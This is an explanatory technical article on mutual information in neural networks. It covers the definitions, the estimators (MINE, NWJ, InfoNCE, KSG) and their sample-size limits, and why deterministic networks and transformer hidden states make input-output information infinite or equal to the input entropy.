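# Estimating mutual information between the inputs and outputs of neural networks, and the proxies used instead

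## What mutual information is and why interpretability researchers want it

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his theory of communication, and Robert Fano later named it. In work on neural networks, one variable is usually an input, such as an image or a prompt. The other is either the output the network computes from that input or the vector of activations at some layer, which researchers call a representation or a hidden state. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, want to know the mutual information because it would measure, in bits, how much information about an input remains at a given layer and how much of an output depends on each part of the input.

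Interpretability researchers usually can't measure the mutual information between a network's inputs and outputs. No procedure estimates it with guarantees when the data is high-dimensional and the form of its distribution is unknown. For a network without randomness, the true value is often infinite or fixed before training. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as how well a second model can reconstruct the input. What a substitute can show depends on how it relates to mutual information, which has an exact definition.

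### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, or in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if it is the natural logarithm. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has 0. Entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to determine a variable's value.

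Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. To compute it, take the entropy of X separately for each value of Y, then average over the values of Y in proportion to their probability. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose X is one of four pictures (a cat, a dog, a car or a truck), each with probability 1/4, so that H(X) is 2 bits. A small network labels the picture "animal" or "vehicle", always correctly. Its output leaves two equally likely pictures, so H(X|Y) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A second network outputs only "cat" or "not cat". A quarter of the time the output is "cat", which identifies the picture. The rest of the time three equally likely pictures remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the mutual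 information is 0.81 bits.

Mutual information measures the average reduction in uncertainty, and a single observation can leave an observer less certain than before. If two fair coins are tossed and X records whether at least one lands heads, X has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the observer sees the first coin land tails, X depends on the second coin alone, and its entropy rises to 1 bit. If the first coin lands heads, X is known and its entropy falls to zero. The two cases are equally likely, so the average entropy after seeing the first coin is 0.5 bits, which is less than the original 0.81.

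A second definition gives the same number. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

Mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent: I(X;Y) = D(p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y)). The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Swapping X and Y doesn't change it. In the animal-or-vehicle network, each of the four possible pairs, such as (cat, animal), has probability 1/4. If the input and output were independent, each of these pairs would have probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2 for every pair, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the mutual information is again 1 bit.

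Activations are usually treated as continuous variables, for which an integral over the density replaces the sum in the definition of entropy. The result is called differential entropy, h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, and it does not count bits the way H does. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 has a differential entropy of −1 bit, and multiplying a variable by 8 adds 3 bits to h without adding any information. Mutual information, h(X) − h(X|Y), is still meaningful because rescaling X shifts both terms equally and leaves their difference unchanged.

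Gaussian variables are the standard case with a simple answer. Let X and Y have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Then Y equals ρX plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 − ρ². A Gaussian of variance σ² has a differential entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²), so h(Y) is ½ ln(2πe) and h(Y|X) is ½ ln(2πe(1 − ρ²)). Subtracting leaves −½ ln(1 − ρ²). For d independent pairs of this kind the contributions add:

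I(X;Y) = −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9 and d = 1, the formula gives 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits. A hundred such pairs give 83 nats, and the value grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. People who build estimators (procedures that approximate a value from samples) like this formula because it gives them a known answer to check against. But it is an easy test. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that the mutual information of Gaussians depends only on the covariance matrix, so estimating it amounts to correlation analysis, which is much easier than the general problem.

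### From one layer to the next

Two theorems make mutual information attractive for studying networks. By the data processing inequality, if a procedure produces Z from Y without further access to X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing can lose information about X but not add any. Mutual information is also invariant, meaning that applying an invertible map to either variable, or to both, leaves it unchanged.

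Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied both to the successive layers of a network. Write T₁, T₂, … for the representations at each layer, every one computed from the layer before. Then

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X; output)

The same chain holds with the correct label in place of the input, so the last layer of even an excellent image classifier holds no more information about what the picture shows than the raw pixels do. Training makes that information easier to read, but mutual information doesn't measure how easy it is to read. The chain requires each layer to depend only on the previous one. If a network has connections that skip layers, T has to include everything that the network passes forward.

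Invertible transformations don't change mutual information, so a layer can scramble its input beyond recognition without losing any. A layer loses information only when it merges different inputs, as the common ReLU activation does by replacing every negative number with zero. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby observe that this invariance has a serious drawback. Randomly shuffling a finite set of input patterns leaves the mutual information between input and output unchanged, so it can't be used to distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one.

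The inequality can also be used to check measurements. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, cite an analysis of the image classifier VGG16 whose estimates obeyed it at all layers but one. True mutual information always obeys the inequality, so some of the estimates must be wrong. *A Viscosity Semigroup Framework for Stable Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes a network whose estimated information about both input and target jumps sharply at the output layer. It correctly warns that the true mutual information has not risen and that the structure has only become easier for the estimator to detect.

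### Two questions about a network

Some researchers want to know how much of the input a representation or an output keeps. Spiridonov and colleagues study this in single layers of image classifiers. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tests whether a language model's hidden state still carries the prompt after the model has generated some text. It follows two different prompts with the same continuation, so any remaining difference between the hidden states must come from the prompts. The answer matters in practice because, according to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), any system that stores or transmits hidden states is handling a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) treats the training of a language model as lossy compression and tracks how much information the model's representations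 hold about the preceding and the following text.

The other question is how much information each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, carries about the output. An answer would be a form of attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed. This information has no single value, because it depends on what else the observer already knows. Suppose two input bits are independent fair coin flips, and the output is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Either bit alone has zero mutual information with the output, yet together they determine it. Conditioning on the second bit fixes this, because the first then carries a full bit about the output. If the two input bits are instead copies of one fair coin flip and the output repeats them, each carries 1 bit alone and nothing given the other.

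We can't answer either question with correlation, because it measures only linear relationships. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X², the correlation is zero, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

Accuracy also fails because two outputs can allow equally accurate guesses about the input while carrying different amounts of information about it. If we guess which of the four pictures a network saw, the best guess after "animal" or "vehicle" is right half the time. The best guess after "cat" is always right, and after "not cat" it is right a third of the time, which also averages to one half over the four pictures. Yet the first network's output carries 1 bit and the second's carries 0.81. Error rates constrain H(X|Y) through Fano's inequality but do not determine it. Conklin and colleagues call a representation's information about the target "expressivity" to distinguish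 it from accuracy on a task.

Reconstruction scores have a similar gap. Spiridonov and colleagues train a decoder to recover a layer's input from its output, and report R², the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers. In simple cases where they could compute the information directly, R² from an optimal decoder ranked the cases almost as the information did (a rank correlation of 0.97). The rankings matched less closely when the decoder was restricted. R² also gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot, so it can give little weight to details such as a line of small print in a photograph, which may hold many bits but hardly any variance.

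*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that researchers often use mutual information to estimate how strongly a representation encodes a concept or a label, but that it does not directly establish a causal mechanism. For example, a layer may hold information that no later layer uses.

### Estimates, bounds and unknown distributions

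The definition requires the probability of every pair (x, y), which researchers occasionally have. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave their networks 12 binary inputs, which makes 4,096 possible patterns, all equally likely by design. They sorted each neuron's activation into 30 intervals and computed the sum directly. They wrote that for large real-world problems, one would have to estimate the values from samples.

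A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each. That allows for about 10^362,500 different images, and nobody knows the probability of any of them. Counting how often each image occurs doesn't help, because in a sample of 10,000 photographs every image normally occurs once, and so does every representation. The mutual information calculated from those frequencies then depends only on the sample size. It is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, for both a trained network and an untrained one, and it would be 19.9 bits with a million photographs.

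Text has the same problem. Conklin and colleagues found that many contexts occur only once in the training data, so they replaced the full context with runs of at most four tokens (words or pieces of words). For most of their results, they used single tokens. This makes the calculation possible, but the result concerns a few tokens rather than a whole prompt.

Researchers therefore nearly always report an estimate, a lower bound or an upper bound. An *estimate* is an approximation that may be above or below the true value. A *lower bound* cannot exceed the true value, so only a high one proves that information is present. An *upper bound* cannot fall below the true value, so only a low one is informative. Some upper bounds are known without any measurement. For example, a layer of ten on-or-off units cannot hold more than 10 bits about anything. Lower bounds usually come from training a model.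 One popular method trains a critic, a network that learns to tell true pairs (x, y) from randomly matched ones. Under some training objectives, a perfect critic would reach the true value, and a worse one gives a lower value. The bound is guaranteed only for averages over the whole distribution, so an average over a finite sample can exceed the true value.

The distinction matters most when comparing layers. If a lower bound falls from 5 bits at one layer to 3 at the next, the second layer may have lost information, or its information may be harder for the model used to compute the bound to extract. Proving a loss requires a lower bound on the first layer that is larger than an upper bound on the second. For example, *TAPIOCA* (2026), a study of removing layers from language models, calls the true distributions infeasible to compute and uses a trained classifier to approximate how much information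 each layer has about the answer to a question. It reports pronounced drops at several layers, but a classifier's failure to find the answer is weak evidence that the information is gone.

Foresti and colleagues contrast critics with the older approach of estimating the densities and plugging them into the formula, which takes little compute but breaks down easily in high dimensions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) calls accurate estimation from finite data "notoriously difficult", and common methods fail when there are no more samples than dimensions. The paper's approach can make neural estimators reliable when the dependence between the variables has a low-dimensional description, even if the data have many dimensions. Without such an assumption, the number of samples limits how large a value any method can certify.

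## Theorems on how many samples an estimate needs

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved how low that limit is. Suppose a method takes N samples of (X, Y) and returns a number B. Suppose also that, for every possible distribution, B is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then for any distribution, however large its mutual information, and any N of 50 or more, the following holds with probability at least 96%:

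B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

The theorem makes no assumption about how the method computes B, so a better network or a cleverer training objective can't get around it.

With a million samples, the limit is 2 × 13.8 + 5 = 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits (69.3 nats) requires at least about 9 × 10^13 samples, since ln N must be at least 32.2. These are small amounts of information for a neural network. If one layer of an image classifier holds 5,000 bits about a photograph and the next holds 3,000, a million photographs are almost never enough to prove that information was lost, because the guaranteed lower bound for the first layer stays below about 47 bits.

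### Why samples can't rule out a simpler distribution

For any distribution, McAllester and Stratos construct a second one that has low mutual information but produces samples that look the same. A method that must be correct for the second distribution therefore can't give a high estimate for the first.

They first do this for KL divergence, using a lemma about rare events. If an event has probability 1/N, then N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. This probability is at least 1/4 for N ≥ 2 and approaches 1/e as N grows, so a million samples miss a one-in-a-million event about 37% of the time.

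Now suppose we want a lower bound on D(P‖Q), where we know P exactly but have only N samples from Q. Mix a little of P into Q:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P

Each sample from Q̃ is drawn from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Every outcome therefore has at least 1/N as much probability under Q̃ as under P, so the ratio P/Q̃ is never above N and D(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N. By the lemma, all N samples come from Q at least a quarter of the time, and in those cases they have the same distribution as samples drawn from Q itself. If the method errs at most 1% of the time, it returns a value above ln N on samples from Q̃ at most 1% of the time. Even if all of those errors occur when every sample came from Q, the method returns a value above ln N on samples from Q at most 4% of the time.

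Mutual information is a KL divergence, where P is the distribution of true pairs and Q is the distribution of randomly matched pairs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) applies the result directly to mutual information and concludes that a high-confidence lower bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. The conclusion is right, but this argument alone doesn't quite prove it, because X and Y are usually not independent in the mixture Q̃, so D(P‖Q̃) is not a mutual information. The result does limit methods whose guarantee holds for any two distributions, including the critic-based methods described below. McAllester and Stratos use entropy instead to cover every method.

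For discrete variables, I(X;Y) can't exceed H(X), so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. If N samples aren't enough to guarantee a high lower bound on entropy, they aren't enough to guarantee one on mutual information either. The same restriction applies to continuous variables, because sorting their values into fine enough bins brings the discrete mutual information as close as we like to the continuous one.

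Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are, so the relevant information in a sample is how many outcomes occur once, how many occur twice, and so on. The second distribution keeps the probabilities of the first distribution's kN² most probable outcomes, where k is a constant, and spreads all the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² most probable. The second distribution therefore has 2kN² possible outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

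The two distributions differ only in the tail, beyond the first kN² outcomes, and the counts can reveal the difference only if some tail outcome occurs twice. Bounding the chance of that is a version of the birthday problem, which is to find the probability that two people in a group share a birthday. N samples form about N²/2 pairs. Each tail outcome has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), so the probability that a given pair matches in the tail is also at most 1/(kN²). The chance of any repeat is then at most about 1/(2k), or 1.5% if k is 34. The method is allowed to exceed ln(2kN²) on the second distribution 1% of the time. Adding 1.5% for a repeat under each distribution gives the theorem's 4%. With k = 34 the limit is 2 ln N + 4.2, slightly below the theorem's 2 ln N + 5.

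Suppose we collect 10,000 photographs and they are all different. We would expect this if there were 10^362,500 equally likely photographs, but also if there were only 6.8 billion, in which case the entropy would be less than 33 bits.

### The exponential term in critic-based bounds

Before this theorem, a result about a popular estimator had seemed to show that far fewer samples were enough. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the estimator, which they call MINE. It rests on a bound due to the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan. Let a critic T assign a score to every pair (x, y). Then, whatever the critic,

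I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_random[e^T]

where E_true is the average over true pairs and E_random is the average over randomly matched ones.

To derive it, write Z for E_random[e^T] and use the critic to reweight the randomly matched pairs, giving a new distribution G(x,y) = p(x)p(y)e^T/Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the right-hand side of the bound from the mutual information leaves

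E_true[ ln p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) − T + ln Z ] = D(p(x,y)‖G)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the bound holds. The bound is exact when G equals the true joint distribution, that is, when T = ln [p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))] up to an additive constant. For the network that labels four pictures "animal" or "vehicle", the best critic gives ln 2 to correct pairs and minus infinity to wrong ones. Half of the randomly matched pairs are correct, so E_random[e^T] is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 and its logarithm is 0. The bound is then ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, which equals the true mutual information.

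In MINE, T is a neural network. The random pairs come from shuffling the y values in a batch, sample averages replace both expectations, and training adjusts the network to make the result as large as possible. The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no logarithm:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − E_random[e^(T−1)]

The NWJ bound follows from the Donsker–Varadhan bound because ln z is never more than z/e, so NWJ is never higher for the same critic. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) gives a family of bounds that runs from Donsker–Varadhan, the tightest, to NWJ, the loosest. But NWJ behaves better on finite samples because, for a fixed critic, its estimate of the bound is correct on average. MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which tends to be too low, and this pushes the estimate up. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019),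 in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that a MINE estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Both formulas contain an average of exponentials, which very rare events can dominate. Suppose a critic's scores range from 0 to 50, and our sample has a million true pairs that all score 50 and a million random pairs that all score 0. The Donsker–Varadhan formula then gives 50 nats. But if the true probability that a random pair scores 50 is one in a million, there is a 37% chance that our sample contains no such pair. The true average Z would then be at least e^50/10^6, so ln Z would be at least 36.2 and the true value of the bound would be at most 13.8 nats. This limit is ln N, with N = 10^6, and a cautious user can't claim more from this sample.

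When mutual information is large, the best critics make the average of e^T over random pairs depend on very rare pairs. For example, let X have 2^100 equally likely values and let Y be a copy of X. The ideal critic gives e^T = 2^100 to matching pairs and 0 to all others. The average of e^T over random pairs is exactly 1, but only matching pairs contribute to it, and they occur on average once in 2^100 draws.

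Belghazi and colleagues had stated a theorem that contradicts this. For a critic with d parameters and scores between −M and M, it put the number of samples needed for accuracy ε at roughly dM³/ε², which is a practical number. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The number of samples required grows with the square of the range of the quantity being averaged. The proof uses M to bound both the scores and their exponentials, but the exponentials can reach e^M. With M = 10, the scores span 20 and the exponentials span about 22,000, so the squared range is more than a million times larger. M also has to grow with the mutual information, because scores between −M and M can't give a bound above 2M. The corrected requirement is therefore exponential in the mutual information.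 With unlimited samples and a large enough network, MINE still converges to the true value.

A perfect critic doesn't solve the problem, as Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed. Let r be the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), which a perfect critic knows exactly. Over random pairs r averages 1, and its variance is E_random[r²] − 1. Averaging r² over random pairs is the same as averaging r over true pairs, so the variance is E_true[r] − 1. By Jensen's inequality, E_true[r] is at least e raised to the average of ln r over true pairs, and that average is the mutual information. With n random pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is therefore at least

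(e^I − 1)/n

and MINE has the same limit when n is large. At 20 nats, keeping the variance at 1 takes at least 485 million random pairs. Song and Ermon proposed an estimator called SMILE that clips the ratios before averaging them. This lowers the variance but can introduce bias. Clipping the largest ratios can also push the estimate above the true value, so SMILE doesn't give a guaranteed lower bound.

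### The ceiling of InfoNCE

InfoNCE is the objective of contrastive predictive coding, a method that van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 for learning representations. It avoids the high variance but has a ceiling. Take K true pairs, and let the critic f score each x against all K values of y:

I(X;Y) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σᵢ ln ( e^f(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ) ]

Each term measures how well the critic picks out the true partner of xᵢ from K candidates.

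Poole and colleagues derive the bound from NWJ by allowing the critic to depend on the whole batch. They set T to 1 plus the logarithm of the ratio in the formula. The exponential term in NWJ then becomes the batch mean of e^f divided by itself, which always equals 1. This cancels the 1 in T and leaves only the average logarithm.

The ceiling of ln K holds for any critic and any data. The sum over j includes the true partner's term, e^f(xᵢ,yᵢ), and its other terms are positive, so the sum is at least e^f(xᵢ,yᵢ). The ratio is therefore at most K, and its logarithm is at most ln K. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) notes that the bound can't be tight once e^I is larger than K. That paper studies physical systems that share only a few bits, where the ceiling is not a problem.

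| Samples | Limit for any guaranteed lower bound | Ceiling of InfoNCE with all samples in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.8 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 1 million | 47.1 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 1 billion | 67.0 bits | 29.9 bits |
| 1 trillion | 86.9 bits | 39.9 bits |

In practice batches are much smaller. With 128 pairs the ceiling is 7 bits, and raising it by one bit means doubling the batch, which quadruples the number of scores to compute. Poole and colleagues note that small batches are enough to train the critic, but that measuring large mutual information still takes a large batch. They also give a compromise between InfoNCE and NWJ, controlled by a parameter α between 0 and 1. The ceiling of this compromise is ln(K/α), so α = 0.01 raises it by 4.6 nats but increases the variance.

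The ceiling also affects what a network learns when it is trained with InfoNCE. Ozair and colleagues give the example of successive frames of a video with many moving objects. Tracking a few of the objects is enough to tell the true next frame from random ones, and tracking the rest barely improves the score. A representation can therefore reach the maximum score while leaving out most of the scene.

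### Nearest neighbours and wide layers

Older estimators without critics have a similar problem. The best known, KSG (after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger), estimates the density around each sample from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and compares the joint density with the separate densities of X and Y. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proved that for two scalar variables, the KSG estimate from N samples can't exceed ln(N − 1) + (k − 1)/k.

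Their example is a variable X spread evenly between 0 and 1, with Y equal to X plus noise spread evenly between 0 and η. As η shrinks, the mutual information approaches ln(1/η). For η = 10⁻⁶ it is 13.8 nats, and with k = 1, KSG needs at least 900,000 samples to come within 0.1 nats of that value. KSG treats the density as constant inside a box around each point and its neighbours, but when Y is nearly a function of X, the points lie close to a diagonal line and most of the box is empty. This matters for neural networks because activations usually depend on the input with little or no noise. Gao and colleagues fit a tilted box to the neighbours instead. Their estimator has no upper limit set by N, but it assumes that the data look like a line or plane at small scales.

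The number of samples needed can also grow with the width of the layer. In *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) consider networks in which every neuron adds Gaussian noise of known size to its activation. The activations of a layer of d neurons are then S + Z, where S is the vector before the noise and Z is the noise. Measuring the layer's information about the input reduces to estimating the differential entropy of S + Z from samples of S. They prove that any estimator that is accurate for every distribution of S with entries between −1 and 1 needs a number of samples exponential in d.

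This is because S might take values only at the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube. If the noise is small, S + Z shows which corner S was at, so the estimator has to find the entropy of a discrete variable with 2^d possible values. More noise lowers the exponent, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with d, even for smooth distributions.

Goldfeld and colleagues also give an estimator that places a Gaussian at each sampled point and computes the entropy of the mixture. Its worst-case error falls as 1/√N, the best possible rate, but the constant grows exponentially with d. For noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a layer of d neurons, with d between 12 and 10,000, avoiding bias in the worst case requires at least 2^(0.99d) samples. For 50 neurons, that is about 8 × 10^14. A particular trained network may need far fewer, but the theorem gives no way to tell from the samples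 whether it does.

### What the limits leave open

The theorem of McAllester and Stratos concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate, and assumptions about the distribution can make a guarantee possible. Without assumptions, certifying the 83 nats shared by 100 independent Gaussian pairs with correlation 0.9 would take almost 10^17 samples. If we know that the variables are Gaussian and which ones are paired, estimating the correlations from a thousand samples usually gives the mutual information to within about half a nat. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) proves error bounds for MINE that account for the size of the network and how closely it can approximate the best critic, but these bounds also require assumptions about the distributions.

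The result is then only as reliable as the assumption, which the samples often can't confirm. Some assumptions are also too strong to be useful here. McAllester and Stratos mention efficient entropy estimators that require a variable to have fewer possible values than there are samples. The entropy of such a variable is already below ln N, and photographs and text have far too many possible values to meet this requirement.

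Upper bounds on entropy are much easier to obtain than lower bounds. Train a model q to predict X and measure its cross-entropy, the average of −ln q(x) on new samples. The true average is never below H(X), whatever the model. If −ln q(x) always lies between 0 and F, then with probability 1 − δ the measured average is within

F √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the true one. The error falls as 1/√N even when the entropy is very large. With F = 1,000 nats and a million samples, it is at most 1.6 nats with 99% confidence.

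The difference arises because one model that predicts well is enough to give an upper bound on entropy, while a lower bound requires ruling out every better model. A million random-looking digits may come from a generator with a 64-bit seed, in which case their entropy is at most 64 bits, even though no ordinary statistical test shows it. McAllester and Stratos remark that a lower bound on entropy amounts to a proof that no superintelligent model could predict the data much better, and that it is unsurprising that such proofs are infeasible.

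They build a difference-of-entropies estimator, which trains one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. Each cross-entropy exceeds the true entropy by the amount of its model's error. The estimate is too high if the model of X alone has the larger error and too low if the other model does, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. The estimator gave 54.7 bits for pairs of English and German sentences that translate each other. For randomly matched sentences, which share no information, it gave −2.6 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Foresti and colleagues found that estimators based on generative models, such as this one, can follow large values that critic-based estimators miss, but need more data than the other kinds.

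When H(X) is known, for example because the experimenter generated the inputs, subtracting the cross-entropy of X given Y from it gives a true lower bound that can be as large as the mutual information itself. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because knowing H(X) is an assumption about the distribution. Poole and colleagues point out that even when H(X) is unknown, we can compare how much information two representations carry about the same data, because H(X) is the same for both and cancels. But this compares two lower bounds, so a lower score doesn't prove that a representation holds less information.

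## Theorems on networks without randomness

The limits on sample size matter when we don't know the distribution. But if a network is deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input, we often know the mutual information between its input X and a representation T without sampling. It is usually either infinite or equal to the entropy of the input. Either way, it is the same for trained and untrained networks, so it doesn't measure what the network has learned.

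### Continuous inputs

Take a single neuron that computes T = tanh(X), where X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Different inputs always give different outputs, so T determines X exactly, down to every binary digit. The first k binary digits of X are equivalent to k fair coin tosses, so for every k

I(X;T) ≥ I(first k digits of X; T) = k bits

and I(X;T) is therefore infinite.

This can happen even when T doesn't determine X. From the output of a neuron that computes tanh(X₁ + X₂), we can't recover the two inputs, but we still learn their sum to infinitely many digits. More generally, round a continuous T to a grid of width w and call the result Q(T). The input determines Q(T), so H(Q(T)|X) is zero, and

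I(X;T) ≥ I(X;Q(T)) = H(Q(T)) ≈ h(T) − log w

As w shrinks, −log w grows without limit.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;T) is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights, if the input has a continuous component and the activation function always slopes upwards, as tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU do. This holds even for a layer with one neuron, because the entropy of the rounded representation grows by at least about n bits each time the grid width halves, where n is the width of the narrowest layer so far.

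The theorem may not apply to networks with ordinary ReLU or step functions, because these functions are constant over part of their input range. Amjad and Geiger build a small network from two ReLU neurons whose output is 0 for inputs below a, b for inputs above a + b, and a ramp in between. If no input falls on the ramp, the output takes only two values and carries at most 1 bit. If the ramp is shifted slightly so that some inputs fall on it, the information becomes infinite.

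An estimator applied to such a network still returns a finite number, but Amjad and Geiger point out that this number reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information. With InfoNCE, for example, a good enough critic would bring the estimate to its ceiling of ln K at every layer.

### Finite datasets

Digital photographs aren't really continuous, and researchers often treat the dataset itself as the distribution. Suppose it has N different examples, all equally likely, and the network gives each a different representation. Then T also has N equally likely values, and X determines T, so

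I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = log N − 0 = log N

By this result, the mutual information between the input and every layer of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network, which has 4,096 equally likely inputs, is 12 bits for almost any weights. They reported values that changed during training, but they had sorted the activations into intervals. Their report began a long dispute over whether networks compress their inputs. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller intervals, and the values approached 8.3 nats, which is 12 bits.

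The value changes only when two examples merge or separate. If two of 10,000 images merge, it falls by 0.0002 bits. Small changes to the weights almost never merge or separate examples, so gradient descent can't train a network to reduce the value.

The same problem affects information about labels. If every example has a distinct representation, T identifies the example, so T carries as much information about the label as the example itself does, however badly the network classifies. A network also doesn't need to lose information to classify well. Amjad and Geiger cite i-RevNet, an image classifier with invertible layers, which matched the best classifiers of its time.

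### Prompts and hidden states of language models

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and each model has a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1 over the random choice of initial weights, a decoder-only transformer (the usual design for language models) maps different prompts to different hidden states at the last token. This holds even though several parts of a transformer merge different vectors. Normalisation, for instance, discards a vector's overall scale.

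Take two prompts s and s′, write θ for the weights and r(s;θ) for the last-token state at the final layer, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

This is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, meaning they have the same state. It is a real-analytic function of θ, which means it equals its power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. In a toy model whose state is tanh(w·e), where e is an adjustable number for each token, tokens a and b collide only if w = 0 or e_a = e_b. Each condition defines a plane in the three-dimensional space of w, e_a and e_b, and a random point has zero probability of lying on either plane.

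One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can switch off everything except that token's embedding, the vector that represents it. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token into the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make at least one pair collide still occupy no volume.

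The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A gradient step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This map is locally invertible almost everywhere, so it can't map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to the last-token state at each layer. Either the layer has collisions whatever the weights, or it has none for almost all weights. The first case applies before any attention layer, where the last position contains only the last token. Wherever the second case applies, the state determines the prompt, so H(prompt|state) is zero and

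I(prompt; state) = H(prompt)

For a million equally likely prompts this is 19.9 bits at every such layer, whether the model is trained or has random weights.

A decoder may nevertheless recover very little of this information. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token inputs from a transformer's last-token state. The decoders recovered 4.7% of the tokens when the transformer was untrained, 5.0% when it had been trained to predict the next token, and 33.5% when it had been trained to regenerate its input. Mutual information is the same in all three cases if no two inputs produce the same state. This is one reason to measure usable information, the part that a specified family of decoders can extract.

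The theorem requires a real-analytic activation function, such as GELU or tanh but not ReLU, and weights that are real numbers of unlimited precision. Von Strauss notes that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both common in practice. Specially constructed weights can also break the result. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping them does not change the output.

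Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models or model families: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. No pair was within the collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last.

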